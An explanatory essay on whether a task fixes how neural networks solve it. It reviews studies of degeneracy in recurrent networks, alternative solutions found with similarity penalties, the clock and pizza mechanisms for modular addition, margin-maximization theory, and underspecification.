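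The network used 132 of these patterns and did almost as well as 13 patterns from a human expert, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement with the correct labels beyond chance) of 0.319 compared with 0.330. But it learned none of the expert's patterns, and its own averaged 12 features each, compared with about five for the expert's. The task and the readable format therefore allowed at least two quite different solutions.

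### Does a readable network explain an ordinary one?

A circuit in a sparse model explains how that model works. It explains a dense model only if both do the task in the same way, and they may not, since nothing required the dense model to be sparse. The contravariance principle gives little reason to expect the same mechanism in both, because closing a quotation mark is an easy task that many mechanisms could perform.

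Gao and colleagues have some evidence that sparse and dense models use similar mechanisms. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. In another experiment, the researchers trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate activity between each sparse model and an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar intervention on a different task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that a readable model can track some of the signals a dense model uses. They do not show that the two kinds of model would develop the same circuit independently, because training pushed the sparse models to match the dense one.

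Researchers have also tried simplifying a network after training it. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a network with 60 million parameters that predicted the responses of neurons in monkey V4. Its designers found compact models with 5,000 times fewer parameters and comparable accuracy. The compact models had similar early filters but combined them differently, which produced different preferences. They are easier to study than the original, but V4 neurons may not combine their inputs the way these models do.

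### One circuit, two tasks

Knowing all of a circuit's wiring may not be enough to tell which parts perform a task. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a simulation of 4,604 neurons in a fly's nerve cord that produces a walking rhythm. They kept the connections fixed and looked for small groups of neurons that could maintain the rhythm with all the others silent. A solution here is a set of neurons rather than a setting of weights. Every set had to include 144 motor neurons and the neuron that starts the walking.

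One task required the active motor neurons to have a strong rhythm on average, while the other required a certain proportion of motor neurons to be individually rhythmic. The search kept ten additional neurons for the first task and four for the second, and only three were in both groups. Both searches used the same simulator and method, so the difference came from the task.

Mahdavi and colleagues caution that the second task is easier, since about one rhythmic motor neuron is enough to satisfy it. They also caution that the search may not have found the smallest sets, which is a serious problem for the claim that the tasks need largely different neurons. They confirm that three additional neurons are enough for the first task, so a set of ten is far from minimal. Two of those three also belong to the set for the second task, so the small overlap may partly reflect unnecessary neurons that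 the search failed to remove.

There is better evidence that the wiring allows several solutions to the same task. When the researchers allowed an average loss of at most 0.05 in the rhythm score, which runs from 0 to 1, they found only one circuit of the smallest passing size. With a limit of 0.10, at least three different circuits of about that size passed. The number of solutions in this simulated circuit depended on how strictly the researchers defined success.

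## Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Harder tasks make the dynamics of trained recurrent networks more alike but their weights less alike. Nobody has yet shown that harder tasks reduce the number of solutions. Experiments on this question measure degeneracy, which is how much networks trained to equal performance on the same task differ in their behaviour on new inputs, their dynamics or their weights. In the most direct test, Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks and varied the tasks' difficulty.

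### The tasks

In the flip-flop task, a network has several input channels, each carrying +1, −1 or 0 at every time step. For each channel, the network must output the most recent nonzero value at every step. If a channel carries +1, 0, 0, −1, 0, the correct output is +1, +1, +1, −1, −1.

The networks update their activity by the rule

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b),

where hₜ lists the activity of all the units at step t, xₜ is the input, W and V are weights, b is the bias, and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A single unit can remember one channel. Suppose it has a weight of 3 on its own previous activity and a weight of 8 on the input. After an input of +1, its activity settles at about 0.995 and stays there, because tanh(3 × 0.995) ≈ 0.995. An input of −1 sends it to −0.995. Three such units can do the three-channel task, so the 128 units in most of these networks left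 plenty of room for other solutions.

A fixed point is a state that the network stays in unless it receives new input, and it is stable if activity returns to it after a small disturbance. Three channels give 2³ = 8 combinations to remember, and trained networks usually store each as a stable fixed point. With 32 channels, the number of combinations exceeds four billion.

The other tasks were producing a sine wave of a given frequency, path integration, and delayed discrimination, in which the network compares the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. Huang and colleagues made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels, going from 3 to 32 in the flip-flop task. They also moved path integration from two dimensions to three. In delayed discrimination, they tried longer delays, and they tried making the network output how much the pulses differed as well as which was larger.

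These changes fit Cao and Yamins's definition of difficulty fairly well. A network that reports both the sign and the size of a difference also solves the task of reporting the sign. The recurrent layer stayed the same size, so the architecture hardly changed.

For each condition, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting weights and stopped training soon after the error reached a fixed threshold, such as a mean squared error of 0.001 for the flip-flop task. The final errors within a condition had a standard deviation of at most 18% of their mean, so the networks performed the task about equally well.

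### Three measures of degeneracy

To measure differences in behaviour, Huang and colleagues doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in delayed discrimination, and recorded each network's error Lᵢ. Behavioural degeneracy is the standard deviation of these errors across the N networks:

σ = √[(1/N) Σ (Lᵢ − L̄)²],

where L̄ is the average error. This measure can miss differences. If one network forgets the first channel and another forgets the second, their errors may be equal even though they fail in different ways.

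To measure differences in dynamics, they used dynamical similarity analysis, which compares the linear rules that best predict how each network's activity changes. Dynamical degeneracy is the average distance over all pairs of networks. They also split each network's activity into two halves and compared the halves. The distances between halves were about a tenth of the distances between different networks, so the differences between networks were not just noise.

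Weight degeneracy is the average over pairs of

min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖,

where P reorders the units. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects that the measures of dynamics and weights capture only how widely the solutions are spread. It defines degeneracy more strictly, in terms of how systems that do the same job respond to a condition they weren't optimised for, which only the behavioural measure tests.

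### More similar dynamics, less similar weights

In all four tasks, adding channels or dimensions made the networks' dynamics and their behaviour on longer trials more alike, but made their weights less alike. Longer delays and the added output had the same effects. The results for dynamics and weights also held for networks that learned to predict a chaotic system, and for a different recurrent architecture on the sine-wave task.

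Some of the increase in dynamical similarity may be trivial. The output is a weighted sum of the units' activity, so the activity of any accurate network must contain the required output signals. The three-channel flip-flop task has three of these signals, and the hardest version has 32. As the signals make up more of the activity, networks will look more alike even if the rest of their activity varies as much as before. The experiment with longer delays is better evidence for the contravariance principle, because the required output stayed the same and the dynamics still became more alike.

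The divergence in weights is harder to interpret. *Contravariance Theory* expects it because networks can perform the same computation with reordered units, rescaled units, or redundant and unused units. But the measure already allows for reordering, and rescaling a tanh unit changes what it computes. Redundancy is possible. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) reports that some recurrent couplings in trained flip-flop networks can be removed with little loss, although which ones varies from network to network. However, a harder task should leave fewer spare units in a network of fixed size, so redundancy does not obviously explain why the distance between weights increases.

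Sign differences that don't affect the computation could explain more of it, because the measure counts them. If two networks are identical except that half of the units in one have flipped signs, the distance between their weights is about √2 ‖W‖ before any reordering. This distance grows in proportion to the weights, so if harder tasks lead to larger weights, networks with the same solution will appear to move apart.

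### The explanation from feature learning

Huang and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to how much a network changes during training. In "lazy" learning, a network keeps most of its random initial features and adjusts how it combines them, while in feature learning it reshapes its features to suit the task. Random features may be good enough for an easy task but not for a hard one, so a hard task should make the network change more.

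They measured this change by the distance ‖W_T − W₀‖ between the final and initial weights, and by how much training altered the effect of small weight changes on the output. Both measures showed more feature learning in harder tasks. Networks that start from different random weights and move further from them can easily end up with weights that are further apart, even if they develop similar features.

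To test whether feature learning causes these trends, the researchers kept the task the same and divided each network's output by a number γ. With a larger γ, a network has to change its internal activity more to produce the same output. As γ increased, the networks' dynamics became more alike and their weights less alike, as they did with harder tasks.

But stronger feature learning made behaviour on longer trials less consistent, while harder tasks made it more consistent. So difficulty can't affect the networks only through feature learning. Huang and colleagues suspect that strong feature learning makes a network overfit to the trial lengths used in training.

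| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The trends in dynamics did not carry over to representations. In an appendix, the researchers compared the networks' activity ignoring its order in time, by finding the directions in which two networks' activity correlated most strongly. None of the four changes in the table had a uniform effect on this measure. The researchers argue that a recurrent network computes through the way one state leads to the next, so networks with similar dynamics can have quite different representations. This is plausible, but it means that support for the contravariance principle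 depends on the measure, and most comparisons between image networks and brains use representations.

### Why were larger networks more alike?

Cao and Yamins suggested tightening the constraints on a network by shrinking it until it is just large enough for its task. Huang and colleagues found that networks became more alike as they grew from 64 to 256 units, with the strength of feature learning held roughly constant. A finer comparison, from 32 to 512 units on the three-channel flip-flop task, showed the same trend.

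The result for weights is weak evidence, because the researchers divided the distance by the number of weights when they compared networks of different sizes. In their standard networks with n units, the initial weights lie between −1/√n and 1/√n. The distance between two such random matrices grows roughly as √n, but the number of weights grows as n². Going from 64 to 256 units would therefore lower the distance per weight about eightfold before any training. The results for dynamics and behaviour don't have this problem, so they still conflict with what Cao and Yamins expected.

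Spare capacity alone cannot explain the results, because reducing the number of units per channel can make the dynamics either more or less alike. They become more alike when a 128-unit network goes from 3 to 32 channels, which reduces the units per channel from about 43 to 4. They become less alike when a three-channel network shrinks from 256 units to 64, which reduces the units per channel from about 85 to 21.

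The best explanation is probably that larger networks have more solutions but reach the same kind of solution more reliably in training. A large network can copy any small one by leaving its extra units disconnected, so it has at least as many solutions. Its training may be more predictable because its starting weights are a random sample, and averages vary less between large samples than between small ones. With four times as many units, they typically vary half as much, so two large networks start in more similar overall states.

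The trend also depends on how the networks learn. When the researchers did not hold feature learning constant, the widest flip-flop networks learned more lazily and their dynamics varied more. This suggests that network size does not affect similarity only by changing which solutions exist.

*Contravariance Theory* raises the possibility that a wide network uses most of its units and is therefore close to the minimum size for its task. That may be true of networks trained on photographs or text, but it can't explain the flip-flop result. A network of 32 units can do the three-channel task, so the task requires at most 32 units, or about 6% of a network of 512.

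The networks may also have all been too large to test Cao and Yamins's suggestion. Three units are enough for the three-channel task, and the smallest network had 32. Networks might become more alike again near the minimum size.

Two penalties made networks more alike at all three levels, which is closer to what Cao and Yamins expected. A sparsity penalty, λ Σ|wᵢ|, pushes individual weights towards zero. A low-rank penalty, λ Σσᵢ, where the σs measure the strength of the independent patterns in the recurrent weights, favours a few dominant patterns. Both limit a solution's complexity without removing units. Limiting complexity may therefore be a better way to tighten the constraints than using fewer units.

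In a later summary of the work, Huang and colleagues recommend that researchers looking for a shared mechanism use harder tasks, larger networks or penalties, and that those modelling differences between individual animals use smaller or lazier networks. This advice is useful, but if researchers choose large networks because they tend to agree, their agreement is partly a result of that choice. It is therefore not good evidence that an animal's brain must use the same mechanism.

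### Earlier disagreements about recurrent networks

Earlier studies had reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether recurrent networks find the same solution. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four architectures and two activation functions. The geometry of the networks' activity depended heavily on their design. On a task that required adding up one of two noisy inputs, some trained networks were more similar to untrained networks than to trained networks with a different activation function.

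The fixed points were much more consistent. In the three-channel flip-flop task, the typical network had eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them steered activity from one corner to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a graph for each network showing which fixed points led to which, and the graphs were very similar across architectures. They left out the networks with an unusual number of fixed points, fewer than 10% of the total, so the comparison somewhat overstates the agreement.

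Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found qualitatively different solutions even among networks with identical settings. They trained 400 small networks on each of three tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses and had to produce a third after the same interval. Some networks timed both intervals with the same sequence of states, with the second pulse returning them to an earlier point in that sequence. Others used a separate sequence for each interval. Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks.

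Turner and colleagues also found that networks solved delayed discrimination in two ways. Some stored the size of the first pulse by holding their activity nearly still, while others used a repeating cycle of activity. Both kinds did well on the training trials, but the cycling networks' answers could oscillate when the pulses were larger or the delays longer.

These two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Turner and colleagues conjecture that networks vary less when a task requires an informative output at every moment, as the flip-flop task does, than when it requires one only at the end of a trial. This is plausible because a task that specifies the output continuously constrains more of the network's activity. How much of the activity a task constrains may therefore matter more than how many things the network must remember.

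A recent experiment fits this pattern. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms and scored only the frequencies present in the units' average activity. In every network, the slowest rhythm depended on a largely separate group of units. But the networks switched between rhythms in several ways, such as changing which units were most active or the relative timing of the units, and the method for a given pair of rhythms varied from network to network.

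### Solutions that ordinary training misses

A task can have more than one solution even when every network trained on it finds the same one. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three memory tasks, varying the random starting weights and their scale. All of them found the textbook solution. For the flip-flop task, this was the cube of stable fixed points. For a task that involved remembering an angle, it was a ring of nearly steady states, one for each angle.

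Qian and Pehlevan then trained a new network on the same task with a penalty for resembling one of the ordinary networks, the reference. The new network minimised

task error + λS, where S = 1 − min ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖².

Here X is the new network's activity, Y is the reference network's activity, and M can be any set of weights for predicting Y from X. S is 1 if weighted sums of the new network's units can reproduce the reference activity perfectly, and 0 if they cannot predict it at all. Before calculating S, the researchers removed the part of each network's activity that directly drives the output. Any accurate network must share that part, so penalising similarity there would interfere with the task.

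The penalty should apply to prediction from the new network to the reference. Suppose the new network copied the reference solution and added irrelevant activity that made up 99% of its variance. It could still predict the reference perfectly, so the penalty would detect the copy. A penalty in the other direction would treat the two as different, because the reference could predict only about 1% of the new network's activity. RSA and CKA would not reliably detect the copy either, since enough irrelevant activity can lower both scores.

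The penalty produced solutions that ordinary training had not found. In the flip-flop task, the first alternative network had no stable fixed points for the eight outputs and relied on oscillating activity. A second alternative, trained with a penalty for resembling either of the first two networks, had a fixed point at each corner of the cube, but these points were unstable, so they could not hold a memory in the usual way. In the angle task, the first alternative stored the angle in a pattern of activity that rotated during the delay.

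The alternatives were usually less accurate than ordinary networks under the conditions used in training, but some did better in harder conditions. The second alternative was moderately better at the flip-flop task when the input was very noisy. In the angle task, the first alternative was clearly better when both the noise and the memory demand were high, but worse when the memory demand was low. These differences suggest that the alternatives were not just the textbook solution in another form.

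The penalty affects only training. An alternative network has the same architecture with different weight values, and it still does the task after the penalty is removed, so it was always a possible solution, but ordinary training did not reach it. The 40 agreements out of 40 do not give even a rough estimate of how many alternatives exist, because training favours some solutions over others. If training chose solutions at random from the whole set, that result would suggest with 95% confidence that alternatives made up less than about 7% of the set.

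The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from Huang and colleagues' results. If 50 networks become more alike as a task gets harder, the harder task may have fewer solutions, or training may find a narrower range of them. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

The alternatives were slightly less accurate, so they arguably aren't full solutions. Qian and Pehlevan trained each network until its error stopped improving, not until it reached a common threshold, so a strict enough standard might exclude some of the alternatives. It is also unclear whether brains use anything similar, though they point to recordings in which the activity that maintains a memory changes over time.

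A better test of the contravariance principle would apply this penalty to tasks of increasing difficulty. If harder tasks leave fewer solutions, accurate networks that do not resemble the reference should become harder to find. Qian and Pehlevan propose a version of this experiment with networks that learn several tasks at once, but they have tried the method only on single, fairly simple tasks.

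## When many solutions fit the task, what decides which one is learned?

When many solutions fit a task, the one a network learns depends on its architecture, biases in training and any extra terms in the objective, such as a penalty for large weights. These influences can be so strong that most trained networks share a mechanism that the task does not require. Inferring a network's internals from its behaviour is therefore risky without knowing what else shaped them.

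### One memory task, several mechanisms

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analysed one of the simplest possible memory tasks. A network receives a brief pulse of size z, and after a delay τ its output must equal z. Its output at other times does not matter. The network is linear and follows the equations

dx/dt = −x + Wx + bu(t), y = cᵀx,

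where x is the activity, u(t) is the pulse, y is the output, and b, W and c are the input, recurrent and readout weights. The readout weights have a total length of 1. Without recurrent weights, activity would fall below 1% of its starting value within five units of time.

Suppose the delay is 5 and a single pattern of activity feeds back on itself with strength 0.9. The pattern decays at a rate of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so a fraction e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 is left when the network has to answer. An input weight of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 makes up for the loss. For a pulse of size 1, the activity cost, which is the squared activity added up over all time, is

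∫ (1.65 e^(−0.1t))² dt = e/0.2 ≈ 13.6.

This strength minimizes the activity penalty for a single pattern, because a weaker pattern needs a larger input and a stronger one persists longer after the readout.

A network with many units can have a much lower activity cost. Its activity has to reach at least 1 at readout, because the output is 1 and the readout weights have length 1. The cost is therefore lowest when the network stays almost silent, produces a short burst at the right time and falls silent again. More units allow a shorter burst. Qian and Pehlevan prove that N units cannot have an activity cost below τ/N, which is 0.05 for 100 units.

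A long chain comes within a small factor of this bound. The pulse starts very faint, and each unit amplifies it and passes it to the next until it reaches the output at time τ. With strong amplification, the cost approaches πτ/N ≈ 0.16, less than an eightieth of the single pattern's cost. But the chain needs large weights. Each unit's activity has to decay at a rate of N/τ = 20, and each unit has to drive the next at a higher rate. Even at a driving rate of exactly 20, the squares of the recurrent weights would add up to about 75,700, compared with 0.81 for the single pattern.

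If only the weights matter, the best solution is a single pattern with a strength just below 1 and an input weight of 1. This pattern hardly fades after the readout, so its activity penalty grows without limit as the strength approaches 1.

Resistance to noise conflicts with low activity. At every moment of the delay, the final output equals the current activity multiplied by the effect that this activity will eventually have on the output. The product must always be 1. If the activity falls to 0.01, its effect has to rise to at least 100, and any noise in the same direction is amplified just as much. Adding this up over the delay gives

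activity cost × noise sensitivity ≥ τ²,

where noise sensitivity measures how much random disturbances accumulate in the output. For a delay of 5, the product is at least 25. A network that depends entirely on a strong input, with no feedback, resists noise well but has enormous activity.

| Mechanism, with a delay of 5 | Squared weights | Activity cost | Noise sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern, strength 0.9 | 3.5 | 13.6 | 5 |
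| One pattern, strength approaching 1 | Approaches 2 | No limit | No limit |
| No feedback, input weight of 148 | About 22,000 | About 11,000 | 0.5 |
| Amplifying chain of 100 units | More than 75,000 | Approaches 0.16 | Grows exponentially with length |

All four mechanisms return the right value at the right time. When Qian and Pehlevan penalised activity and noise but barely penalised the weights, they got another type of solution, which kept activity roughly constant during the delay and spread it over many patterns.

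Ordinary training favours the single pattern. Gradient descent from small starting weights aligns the input, recurrent and readout weights with one direction and strengthens them together. For a delay of 5, the equations for this process give a final strength of about 1.15, which would make activity grow forever after the readout. If the strength cannot exceed 1, training finds the solution with the smallest weights. This bias may help explain why ordinary networks kept finding the textbook solutions in the 2025 search for alternatives.

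These mechanisms produce different outputs before and after the readout, so a stricter task would rule some of them out. But the penalties still conflicted when Qian and Pehlevan trained nonlinear networks to hold the right output for a period of time. When the penalty on activity was strong enough, the usual stable fixed points disappeared, and the networks relied on a timed sequence of activity instead.

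They also compared networks with mice that had to remember a left or right cue. They trained networks to reproduce one choice-related signal from a motor area of the mouse brain, then tested the networks' predictions for a later period left out of training. Networks with an intermediate preference for low activity predicted this period better than networks at either extreme. In networks that used less activity, disturbing small patterns of activity could reverse the choice, as in the mice. So patterns that account for little of the activity can still control behaviour.

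### Addition on a clock face

Researchers understand this kind of selection best for modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, where three hours after 10 is 1. With p = 59, there are only 59² = 3,481 inputs, so researchers can check the network's answer to every one.

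Many trained networks solve the task by placing the numbers on a circle. The number a goes at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two angles then adds the two numbers, and going past the top of the circle takes care of the remainder. The network gives each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other. Because this solution represents numbers as waves, researchers call it a Fourier solution.

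With p = 59, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the best wrong answer, which scores 0.994. Adding the scores at frequencies 3, 17 and 44 gives the right answer 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94. The gap widens because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency usually scores low at another.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks compute these scores in at least two ways. The "clock" method, which Nanda and colleagues had already discovered in a transformer, uses the identity

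cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b.

This requires multiplying a value from one input by a value from the other, which a transformer's attention can do.

The "pizza" method averages the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the direction of the line gives the answer. Rectified units can read the direction without multiplying inputs, because they can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

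|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The extra factor at the front makes the method unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles reduces the problem, since numbers that are opposite on one may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

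The architecture largely determines which of the two methods a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of a transformer's attention could depend on the input, from none to the normal amount. Networks with little input-dependent attention learned the pizza method, and those with more learned the clock method. Wider networks needed more of it to learn the clock method. Some networks seemed to combine the two.

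Pizza and clock networks can both answer all 3,481 questions correctly, so the answers alone would not show which method a network uses. The scores behind the answers are more informative, because the right answer's score depends on how far apart a and b are if the network is a pizza network, but mostly does not if it is a clock network. For one pizza network restricted to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75%. Researchers can therefore identify a mechanism from behaviour if they know which alternatives to compare and can measure finely enough to tell them apart.

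Some networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others learned shapes such as lines or three-dimensional curves. The criterion for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have used a similar method. Still, the clock and the pizza were the best-understood solutions but may not have been the most common.

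### Why waves and not a lookup table?

Modular addition does not force a network to use waves. A network could instead memorise the answer to every pair of numbers. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, describe such a network and explain why training should avoid it. In the architecture they study, each hidden unit adds one weight for a and one for b, squares the sum and multiplies the result by its output weights:

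(u_a + v_b)² w.

Two of these units can recognise one particular pair. Since (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4st, the difference between their outputs is zero unless both numbers match the pair. Repeating this for every pair takes 2p² units and gives a perfect lookup table without any simple wave pattern.

The explanation depends on the margin. For one input, the margin is the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score among the wrong answers. A network's margin is the smallest of these gaps over all inputs, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. An earlier theorem shows that the margins of the best solutions to the training objective approach the largest possible margin as a penalty on weights becomes very weak.

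Morwani and colleagues prove that, in a network of this type with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, every solution with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each unit that does anything uses a single frequency.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit.

A unit contributes most to the average margin when it uses a single frequency. Its contribution is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of three strengths, one each for u, v and w. The fixed weight size limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a unit divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 1/√2 of its single-frequency value, and each product falls to about 0.35 of its single-frequency value. Together, the two products contribute about 0.71 as much as a single frequency would.

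The network as a whole needs every frequency to keep the scores of all the wrong answers equally far below the score of the right one. With p = 71, there are 35 frequencies. If they all have equal weight, the right answer scores 35 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. If some frequencies were missing, certain wrong answers would score closer to the right one.

For p = 71, the theorem gives a maximum margin of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. The lookup table reaches only about 7.6 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of that, even with the best balance between its input and output weights.

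Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 500 units on this task. It approached the maximum margin, and almost every unit used a single frequency. This supports the theorem's description of the trained network. It is weaker evidence that training selects against lookup tables, because the lookup table they describe would need 10,082 units, too many for this network to have learned it.

The proof assumes squared activations, no biases, an unusual way of measuring weight size, and training on every possible input. It also describes the best solution, which gradient descent may not reach. With rectified units and an ordinary weight penalty, the trained units were close to the prediction, but only about 90% of their strength was at one frequency.

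Within these limits, training bias also acts as a constraint. A wide enough network could solve the task with the lookup table, but the bias toward a large margin rules that solution out. Someone could therefore predict the features without looking inside the network, which is the kind of top-down explanation that Cao and Yamins want. But the prediction depends on an assumption about training as well as the task.

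### Are the clock and the pizza the same algorithm?

The theorem requires every frequency, but transformers trained on modular addition usually learn only a few. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that adding layers, or letting the network learn how to represent its inputs, greatly reduces the number of frequencies. They argue that all these networks nevertheless follow one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

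The exact Chinese remainder theorem shows how to reconstruct a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists.

A prime number such as 59 has no factors that give exact groups like these, but a wave can give approximate ones. At frequency 17, the numbers 0, 7 and 14 are close together on the circle, because 17 × 7 = 119 is one more than 2 × 59. A unit that responds most strongly to 0 therefore responds almost as strongly to 7 and 52, and slightly less to 14 and 45. When the unit is active, the answer is probably in this group. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and the right answer is the number that all the groups have in common.

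McCracken and colleagues prove that randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough if their number grows with the logarithm of p. For a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by at least a tenth of its own score, their formula requires five frequencies when p is 59 and 11 when p is about 59,000. They also found that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically in trained networks, for both prime and composite moduli.

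This theory fits both the clock and the pizza, which add up evidence from several waves, but it does not show that they are the same mechanism. The clock multiplies two inputs while the pizza averages them, and only the pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. McCracken and colleagues accept that implementations can differ, and compare them to computer programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. A network's behaviour may therefore let us infer its general strategy, but not how its units carry it out. Even the general strategy is not strictly necessary, since they note that a network can solve the task with one frequency, although training rarely produces such a network.

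### When rules do not fix the meaning of a concept

Some systems combine a network with explicit logical rules. The network assigns concepts to images, and training checks whether the concepts obey the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) examines when the rules determine what each of the network's concepts means. It sets up the question so that a computer can list every assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules.

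Their smallest ambiguous case has two concepts, the handwritten digits 0 and 1. The rule concerns only whether two digits differ. A network can read each digit correctly, or read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Reversing both digits never changes whether they differ, so both readings satisfy the rule for every pair of images. More training examples of the same kind would not rule out the reversed reading, but one labelled digit would.

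In a slightly larger case, four outputs each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The digits for the first and fourth outputs must add up to 3, and so must those for the second and third. Of the 24 possible assignments, eight satisfy both rules. If the second output is fixed as 1, the third must be 2, which leaves two ways to assign 0 and 3 to the first and fourth.

Testing whether any two concepts can be swapped can miss ambiguity. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous output, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but the outputs can still be read as 0, 1, 2, as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the intended meanings are the only valid ones is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

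They then examined eight benchmark tasks. Requiring each output to have a different meaning removed all the alternatives in only two of them. Two driving tasks, each with 21 outputs, still had at least 10,000 alternatives. Without that requirement, their repair procedure removed the ambiguity from one driving task by fixing the meanings of all 21 outputs, but failed on the other. The analysis used only eight artificial examples for each driving task, so a full training set might rule out many of these alternatives.

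These ambiguities often come from symmetry, which also explains why modular addition does not favour any one frequency. When p is prime, multiplying every number by 3 turns each correct sum into another correct sum, so a network can wind the numbers round the circle three times instead of once. A network's obeying the rules is therefore poor evidence of what its concepts mean unless someone has checked for such alternatives. Even after that check, two networks whose outputs have the same meanings could compute them differently.

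### The same picture from an orderly and a disorderly network

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces an image. Each hidden unit's activity across those points can also be displayed as an image.

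Users of the website Picbreeder evolved networks that generate images. They repeatedly chose images they liked, and the site made varied copies of the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train networks with the same architecture to reproduce the finished images. The evolved and trained networks had nearly identical outputs.

Their internals were very different. In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, the units' images showed recognisable parts and the left-right symmetry of the whole. Changing one weight could open the mouth, and changing another could close an eye. In the trained network, the units' images were irregular, and changing a weight usually distorted the skull in ways that matched none of its parts. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such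 as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changes to one feature also affect others.

This result is a strong counterexample to the idea that good output implies orderly internals. Someone who saw only the picture could not tell the networks apart, but changing their weights immediately revealed the difference. The result is consistent with the contravariance principle, because drawing one fixed image is an easy task and should have many solutions.

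The comparison does not show what caused the difference. The evolved networks had a long history of producing other images that people found interesting, while the trained networks had a single target from the start. The order could come from evolution, the changing goals, people's choices or some combination. The sample of images was also very small. Kumar and colleagues suggest that similar disorder in large models could harm their ability to generalise and to keep learning, but this experiment does not test that.

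### Equal test scores, different behaviour elsewhere

The clock and pizza networks agree on every possible input. Most tasks have too many inputs to check, so two networks with the same test score may give different answers on untested inputs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave differently under new conditions.

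They introduce the problem with a standard epidemic model. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long that person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.4 per day and D is 5 days. Early case counts therefore don't show which pair of values is correct, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair and about 15% with the second.

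D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. The copies' accuracy was almost the same on ordinary test photographs but varied much more on altered ones, such as pixelated images. Networks that detected eye disease in medical scans also differed more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

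The training objective did not favour copies that were more robust to pixelation, and training bias was not enough to determine how robust each copy became, so this depended on the random seed. In modular addition, by contrast, the preference for a large margin nearly determines the form of each unit.

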